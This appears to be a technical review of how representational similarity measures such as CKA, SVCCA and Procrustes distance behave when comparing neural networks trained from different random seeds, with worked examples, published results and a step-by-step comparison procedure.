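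Suppose that 1,000 inputs vary equally along 10 directions of a layer, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Pick 10 inputs, chosen so that membership of this group is uncorrelated with all 10 directions, and move them a distance of 30 along an eleventh direction that the layer wasn't using. The variance along the new direction is 30² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 8.9. The CKA between the old and new representations is therefore

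10 / (√10 · √(10 + 8.9²)) ≈ 0.33.

The Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.74, but any linear classifier trained before the change still makes exactly the same predictions if it gives the new direction a weight of zero. Mean CCA stays at 1 because the new subspace contains the old one. 99% of the inputs have kept their positions relative to one another, even though CKA is 0.33, which would normally suggest that two layers differ a great deal.

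### Changing the score without changing the function

In this example the classifier has to ignore the new direction. Theiss and colleagues study changes to a network that leave its output exactly the same for every possible input, and prove how far such changes can move a similarity score. Their networks have one hidden layer. They show that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden activations in only three ways:

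- **Scaling.** A ReLU unit's activations can grow by any positive factor if its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor.
- **Duplication.** Several copies of a unit can share the outgoing weights of the original.
- **Addition.** A new unit has no effect on the output if its outgoing weights are zero, or if other new units cancel its contribution.

The Gram matrix XXᵀ is a sum with one term, xⱼxⱼᵀ, for each unit *j*. Scaling a unit by *c* multiplies its term by *c*². Replacing a unit with *k* copies multiplies its term by *k*, so replacing it with nine copies has the same effect as tripling its activations. Adding a unit adds a new term, no matter how little that unit affects the output.

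Theiss and colleagues measure similarity by correlating the off-diagonal entries of a network's uncentred Gram matrix with those of a fixed reference, which might come from brain recordings. CKA and Procrustes distance are different measures, but they also depend on the Gram matrix, and the same changes affect them. Each row of the table compares the original small matrix with an altered version that could belong to a ReLU network computing the same function. The idle unit in the last row has outgoing weights of zero.

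| Change to the original | CKA | Procrustes distance | Mean CCA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the units | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Triple the first unit | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace the first unit with nine copies | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Add an idle unit with responses 20x3 | 0.004 | 1.36 | 1 | 0 |

The idle unit makes two networks with identical outputs look almost unrelated, and it can also make different networks look the same. A layer whose only unit is x3 has a CKA of 0 with the original, but a CKA of almost exactly 1 with the version that contains the idle unit. Adding the idle unit also raises the original's mean CCA from 0.5 to 1 when it is compared with the matrix with columns x1 and x3.

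For ReLU networks and a fixed reference, the range of scores that networks computing the same function can produce grows with the width of the layer until it reaches a maximum, which is the same for all functions. If the inputs are images or other data with many dimensions, and the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of dimensions, the scores can usually get arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference.

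Reaching both extremes for an arbitrary reference may take a very wide layer. Theiss and colleagues prove that *P*(*P* − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough for *P* inputs, which is 4,949 extra units for 100 inputs and 499,499 for 1,000, though fewer might be enough. Imitating another network takes far fewer extra units, and can be done by adding copies of that network's hidden units with outgoing weights of zero, then scaling up the copies until they dominate the Gram matrix.

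### Why invariance to rotation doesn't help

A rotation-invariant measure ignores changes that leave the Gram matrix the same. Scaling, duplication and addition change the Gram matrix, so the measure detects them even though the network's output stays the same. Conversely, it ignores rotations before a ReLU, although these generally change the output.

Invariance to rotation helps where a network's weights can compensate for a rotation, as in the residual stream of many Transformers. Karasan rotated the residual streams of five language models and adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate, which left the models' outputs the same to within rounding error. Two rotation-invariant scores, which compare a model's activations for a passage with its activations for an answer, changed by less than 0.0000001. Karasan also tested a method that depends on the choice of axes. It estimates how many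 principal components are meaningful by comparing them with the components found after each unit's activations are shuffled separately. In the typical comparison, the rotation changed this estimate for 79% of the passages. It also reversed 26% of the decisions about whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general result about another kind of change that rotation invariance doesn't cover. The earlier example of ReLU units that respond to a point on a circle is one case of it. If the inputs have a symmetry, such as images that are equally likely at any orientation, applying that symmetry to a network's code doesn't affect performance on any task that respects the symmetry. But the Gram matrix stays the same only if the symmetry acts on the activations as a rotation, which it generally doesn't in nonlinear networks. If the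 task treats some orientations differently, the codes may no longer be equally good, and a lower score could reflect a real difference.

### Whether trained networks reach the extremes

Theiss and colleagues constructed their extreme cases rather than training networks to produce them, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce the most extreme ones. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, changing its incoming weights doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent won't adjust those weights to make its activations large. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, would shrink the incoming weights.

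Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the smallest weights can remove the ambiguity. Let *w* be a ReLU unit's incoming weights (including the bias) and *a* its outgoing weights. Scaling the unit leaves the product ‖w‖‖a‖ unchanged, and for a given product, ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² is smallest when the two lengths are equal. The unit's term in the Gram matrix is proportional to ‖w‖², which then equals ‖w‖‖a‖, the strength of the unit's contribution to the output. Splitting the unit into copies no longer changes the Gram matrix, because the copies' terms add up to the original term. Idle units disappear because they add to the size of the weights without contributing to the output.

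The network with the smallest total squared weights therefore represents each feature in proportion to how much the output depends on it. ReLU units with opposite incoming weights can sometimes trade contributions, so the Gram matrix may still not be unique. If a further condition rules this out, all the smallest-weight networks that these changes can reach have the same Gram matrix, whatever their width. A CKA below 1 between two such networks would then mean that their functions differ. Weight decay pushes networks toward smaller weights but doesn't guarantee that they reach the minimum.

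Some variation does appear in trained networks. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden ReLU units on XOR, a task in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training from random starting points produced six main solutions, in two families whose Gram matrices were nearly uncorrelated. Both families give the right answers on the four possible input pairs but compute different functions on values in between. A low score therefore correctly indicates a difference that testing only those four pairs would miss. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth report that random variation during training can also make a network's representation drift among equally good alternatives, and that the Gram matrix drifts with it. They found similar effects in networks trained to encode images.

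These results also bear on the contravariance principle, the claim that harder tasks leave networks fewer ways to succeed. Theiss and colleagues object that wide networks can implement the same function in many ways however hard the task is, and that harder tasks usually involve larger models. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems avoid this objection by assuming that trained networks have no redundant units, which rules out both idle units and duplicates. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much redundancy remains after training. Small weights alone wouldn't show that a network lacks redundancy, because splitting a unit into copies need not increase the network's total squared weights.

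## What SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes can show about different seeds

Many questions about seeds concern whole layers, and researchers can answer them without matching units, usually by comparing one score with another. A CKA of 0.8 between two seeds means little alone, but it is informative if networks trained on different data have a CKA of only 0.5 at the same layer and on the same inputs.

### Which layers correspond

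Kornblith and colleagues used this question to test the measures. If two networks differ only in their initialisation, the layer most similar to the first network's layer 5 should be the second network's layer 5. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and checked, for every layer of every network, whether the highest-scoring layer in each other network was the corresponding one. Each network had nine layers besides the final outputs, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

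| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Most CCA methods did about as well as guessing, and changing SVCCA's truncation threshold didn't help. The mean CCA correlation did far worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic error. Differences in width are a likely cause, because CCA is biased towards the widest layer, whichever layer is correct. When flattened, the first layer of these networks has 16,384 columns and the seventh has 2,304. With 50,000 training images, two unrelated layers the size of the seventh would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.05, while an unrelated layer as wide as the first would score about 0.33 against the seventh.

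The results for Transformers fit this explanation, because all their layers have the same width. Guessing among the 12 sublayers would be right 8% of the time. SVCCA (with the mean squared correlation) was right 85% to 91% of the time, PWCCA 87% to 96% and linear CKA 74% to 96%, depending on where in the sublayer Kornblith and colleagues recorded the activations. No measure was best at all four recording points. Only regression did badly at any of them, falling to 37% at the end of the sublayer. The gap between 99.3% and 15.1% therefore applies to small convolutional networks whose layers differ in width, and doesn't rank the measures in general.

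Later work also made the layer-matching test look less decisive. In the BERT experiments by Ding and colleagues, CKA matched corresponding layers across seeds better than PWCCA did, but it was less sensitive to the loss of information that a probe needed. A measure can pass the test partly because it is insensitive to real differences between seeds. Passing also requires only that the corresponding layer scores higher than the others. If that layer scores 0.3 and the rest score 0.2, the measure passes even though the two corresponding layers are not very similar.

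Even with a good measure, layers can be hard to tell apart across seeds, because some networks have many layers with very similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues built deeper networks by repeating layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but at eight times the depth it fell to 91.3%, and more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one as measured by CKA. To check this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little.

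### Whether width matters more than the seed

A researcher can test whether a design choice affects a representation by checking whether networks that differ in that choice are less similar to each other than networks that differ only in their seed.

Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks of the same width trained from different seeds rose towards 1 as the layers got wider. Early layers reached high scores at smaller widths than later ones. Networks were also generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network.

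Morcos and colleagues had already used CCA to find greater similarity in wider networks. Both results need checking because the null baselines of CKA and CCA also rise with width. The CKA scores were computed with ordinary CKA on 10,000 test images, so some of the increase could be inflation. Debiased CKA or row shuffles would show how much of it is.

Even if the trend is real, it may not hold for individual units. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, the correlations between matched units hardly changed with width.

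### Whether the training data matters more than the seed

Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, and compared the same layer across all of them. Early layers were similar even between networks trained on different datasets, but later layers were not. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the agreement in the early layers came from training. The two datasets are closely related, and early layers might differ too if the datasets had less in common.

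Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, varied the training text as well as the seed. He trained 25 language models with the GPT-2-small architecture, using five seeds for each of five training sets: simple English stories, Python programs, C functions, and the same C functions translated into assembly language and into machine code. He then gave all the models 243 English sentences and computed linear CKA, averaged over the last eight of the 12 blocks.

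| Models compared | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Two seeds, English stories | 0.90 |
| Two seeds, machine code | 0.86 |
| Two seeds, C | 0.81 |
| Two seeds, Python | 0.71 |
| Two seeds, assembly | 0.69 |
| Two untrained models | 0.67 |
| C and assembly | 0.62 |
| Python and C | 0.50 |
| Python and machine code | 0.23 |

Changing the training text altered the representations more than changing the seed did. Even models trained on C and assembly, the most similar pair of code corpora, had lower similarity scores than any two seeds trained on the same text. Content may not be the only reason, because training covered the Python text almost seven times but only about a third of the assembly text.

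Two untrained models have a CKA of 0.67, almost as high as the 0.69 between assembly seeds, so the 0.69 alone doesn't show that training produced considerable agreement. The untrained score comes from a single pair, so the small difference between the scores is weak evidence either way.

The sample is also small, with 243 sentences for 768 units, so chance inflates these scores. The null baseline for CKA is the participation ratio divided by *n*, when we measure both on the same *n* inputs. The models trained on English had a ratio of about 26, so their baseline is about 0.11. The untrained models had ratios between 62 and 83, so their baselines are between 0.26 and 0.34. The true baselines may be somewhat higher, because each model read a sentence together with the earlier sentences on the same topic, so the inputs aren't independent. Chance still seems unlikely to explain most of the agreement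 between seeds.

The models trained on machine code had a participation ratio of only about three, so their high CKA of 0.86 mostly reflects agreement along a few dominant directions. They also predicted brain activity for these sentences about as poorly as the untrained models did, which shows that seeds can agree closely on a representation that isn't especially useful for that task.

### Whether architecture matters more than the seed

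Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their activations from each step to the next. They combined four architectures, two activation functions (ReLU and tanh, a smooth S-shaped function), three widths and four strengths of weight penalty. They used 30 seeds for each of these 96 combinations, giving 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

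They measured the distance between networks as 1 minus the mean SVCCA correlation and plotted the networks so that similar ones lay close together. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters. In these tasks, then, both choices affected the geometry enough to be distinguished from the variation between seeds.

For one task, the researchers also included untrained networks. Trained and untrained ReLU networks were closer to each other, on average, than either group was to the tanh networks. The activation function affected the score more than learning the task did. Isolating the effect of the seed therefore requires keeping the activation function the same, and a high score between two trained ReLU networks has to be compared with the score between two untrained ones.

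Maheswaranathan and colleagues then compared how the networks solved the tasks by looking for fixed points, which are states a network stays in while its input doesn't change. In one task, a network has to remember the latest value of each of three on-off signals, which gives eight combinations. A typical network had one stable fixed point for each combination, along with unstable ones that steered its activity between the stable ones. The pattern of connections between these points was much the same across architectures, even though SVCCA separated the architectures.

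The comparison of fixed points left out the under 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, which makes the solutions look slightly more uniform than they were. In another task, the fixed points still differed by activation function. But the first task shows that two groups of networks can differ consistently in SVCCA and still solve the problem the same way.

### When layers settle during training

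Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer at many points in training with its final state, in a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, layers closer to the input broadly settled earlier, but the layers at the very top didn't fit this pattern.

When researchers compare a network halfway through training with the same network at the end, unit 17 is the same unit in both. They can compare each unit with its own later responses, so they don't need a measure that ignores the order of the units. SVCCA shows only when the subspace stops changing. The units could still rotate within it while the next layer's weights compensated.

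Early layers may also start out more similar to their final state than later layers do. If the first layer applies 3-by-3 filters to a colour image, each filter takes 27 numbers as input at a time. If 27 of the filters are linearly independent, their responses before the nonlinearity span the whole 27-dimensional space, whatever their exact weights. CCA would then give this layer a perfect match with its final state before training began. SVCCA's truncation and the nonlinearity weaken the effect, but the similarity between a layer's initial and final states is still an important baseline.

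Raghu and colleagues followed up their observation by freezing layers one after another during training. In the convolutional network, they froze the third of ten layers 30% of the way through. Freezing layers saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. These results only weakly support the idea that early layers had finished learning something important, because vision networks can do fairly well even with random features in their first layers.

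Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used stronger tests of a similar claim. They trained image classifiers on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which made the networks much worse at the first task. CKA between each layer before and after the second task was high for the lower layers and much lower for the higher ones. The researchers then intervened in two ways:

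- They froze the lowest layers during the second task. This had little effect on how well the networks learned it, so those layers had not needed to change much.
- After the second task, they reset some layers to their earlier weights. Resetting the highest layers significantly improved accuracy on the first task, and resetting the lowest layers helped less.

These results held for three families of convolutional network. The interventions matter because a change in CKA doesn't by itself imply forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues describe a method that prevents forgetting even when the higher layers change by an arbitrarily large amount.

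### Language models trained from several seeds

Training a language model many times is expensive, so until recently few researchers had enough seeds to study. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the public Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Performance, intermediate representations and weights were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

Similarity between seeds can still rise and fall during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measured how much the seeds' predicted probabilities for the next token differed throughout training. The predictions converged sharply, diverged sharply, then slowly converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. De Varda and colleagues found a similar pattern in how well units matched across Pythia seeds. The resemblance may be a coincidence,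 but comparing seeds at a single checkpoint could clearly mislead.

Experiments can also use CKA between seeds as an outcome measure. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small Transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. Some started with 20 epochs on a self-contained part of the grammar, and others trained on the full grammar throughout. Each condition had 30 seeds, which gave 435 pairs to average over. For two-layer networks tested on sentences from the full grammar, starting with part of the grammar raised the average CKA between attention layers (which move information between positions in the sentence) from 0.249 to 0.303. Average CKA between MLP layers fell slightly, from 0.535 to 0.511.

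The early training therefore made seeds more alike in only one kind of layer. CKA alone couldn't show what had changed, so Schulz and colleagues had to look at particular sentences. In the attention layers, sentences made up entirely of the practised part had moved closer together, and so had sentences without it.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) compares three seeds less directly. For each seed, it computes CKA between every pair of layers within the network, then compares the resulting tables across seeds. The tables were very similar, which shows that the representations change from layer to layer in a similar pattern, but not that the representations themselves are similar across seeds. Two networks could each have nearly identical third and fourth layers without those layers having anything in common across the networks. The models also inherited their Transformer blocks from earlier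 training on formal logic, which may have given the seeds a common starting point.

### Which inputs the networks agree on

A single score for a pair of layers doesn't show how agreement varies between inputs. Procrustes alignment can, because after rotation we can compare each input's position in the two networks. Saha and colleagues rotated their image classifiers into a shared space, then calculated how closely the networks agreed on each new image.

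The networks agreed most on clear, typical examples of a category and least on cluttered or unusual images. They also tended to agree more on images that more of the classifiers labeled the same way. Ranking the images by agreement gave similar results for convolutional networks and Transformers, but a largely unrelated order for untrained networks, so the pattern depends on training. These collections mixed architectures. Using the same method on ten seeds of one architecture would show which images the seed affects most, but not which units respond differently.

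### Pairing features before comparing spaces

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) first matches the sparse autoencoder features of two language models by the correlation of their activations, then uses SVCCA to compare the weights that define the matched features in each model. Each row of the two matrices stands for a pair of matched features rather than an input, so SVCCA measures whether these features have similar relations to one another in both models. The paper reports evidence that they do in a range of models.

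The matching step now determines which rows correspond, so matching errors affect the SVCCA score. Keeping only strongly correlated pairs also limits the conclusion to features that the models share. Shuffling the pairs gives a null baseline for the second step but doesn't correct for this selection.

Chance matches can be a problem when there are many rare features. *Towards Universality* (2024) used a million tokens to find the best match for each feature of a Pythia model among 24,576 Mamba features. Suppose a feature is active on ten of those tokens, and so is each candidate. Two or three candidates would share one active token with the feature by chance, giving each a correlation of about 0.1 with it.

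Both papers compare different models. Using their methods on seeds would also require the earlier check of how well features match between autoencoders trained on the same model. The result of that check can depend heavily on the autoencoder's size. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), about 93% of features recurred when a 15-feature autoencoder was retrained from different seeds. The paper cites a figure of about 30% for large autoencoders.

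### A seed comparison, step by step

Suppose a researcher has trained an image classifier from ten seeds and wants to know whether they lead to the same representation at layer 5, which has 512 units. A careful comparison could go as follows:

1. Fix the question and the layer in advance. "Do the seeds arrange images in the same way at layer 5?" is a question about geometry. "Do the same units recur?" is a question about axes.
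2. Choose measures with suitable invariances. For the arrangement of images, use debiased CKA and Procrustes distance, since they weight directions differently. For units, use one-to-one matching.
3. Use many more inputs than units. With 20,000 images that the networks didn't train on, ordinary CKA would have a null baseline of at most about 512/20,512, or 0.025.
4. Compute the score for all 45 pairs of seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.
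5. Do the same for ten untrained networks, and for the trained networks after shuffling the rows of one matrix in each pair.
6. If the claim concerns units, choose the matches on half of the images and score them on the other half. Repeat this after rotating one network's activations, for both trained and untrained networks.

The 45 scores in the fourth step aren't independent, because each network appears in nine of them. Suppose nine of the networks have a CKA of 0.9 with each other, and the tenth has a CKA of 0.5 with the rest. The average is 0.82. Treating the 45 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.024, which is far too small because all the low scores come from one network.

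*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), which also compares ten seeds per condition, deals with this by leaving out one network at a time and recalculating the average. This method is called the jackknife. For *m* networks, the standard error is

√(((*m* − 1)/*m*) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²),

where aᵢ is the average without network *i*, and ā is the mean of these averages. In the example, leaving out the unusual network gives 0.90 and leaving out any other gives 0.81. The standard error is 0.08, more than three times the first estimate.

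The results of the whole comparison might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Networks compared | Debiased CKA | Procrustes distance | Mean matched correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained seeds | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Trained seeds, one rotated | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Untrained seeds | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Untrained seeds, one rotated | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Trained seeds, rows shuffled | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.00 |

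If the differences are large compared with their standard errors, the researcher can conclude that trained networks with different seeds arrange these images more similarly at layer 5 than untrained networks do. The last column also supports a modest claim about axes, because native units match better than rotated ones by 0.05 after training, compared with 0.01 before it, although the matches are weak. Claiming that the networks behave alike would require a separate test of their behaviour.

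A CKA of 0.80 doesn't show that the seeds learned the same units. The CKA is still 0.80 in the second row, where a random rotation has mixed all the units of one network together.
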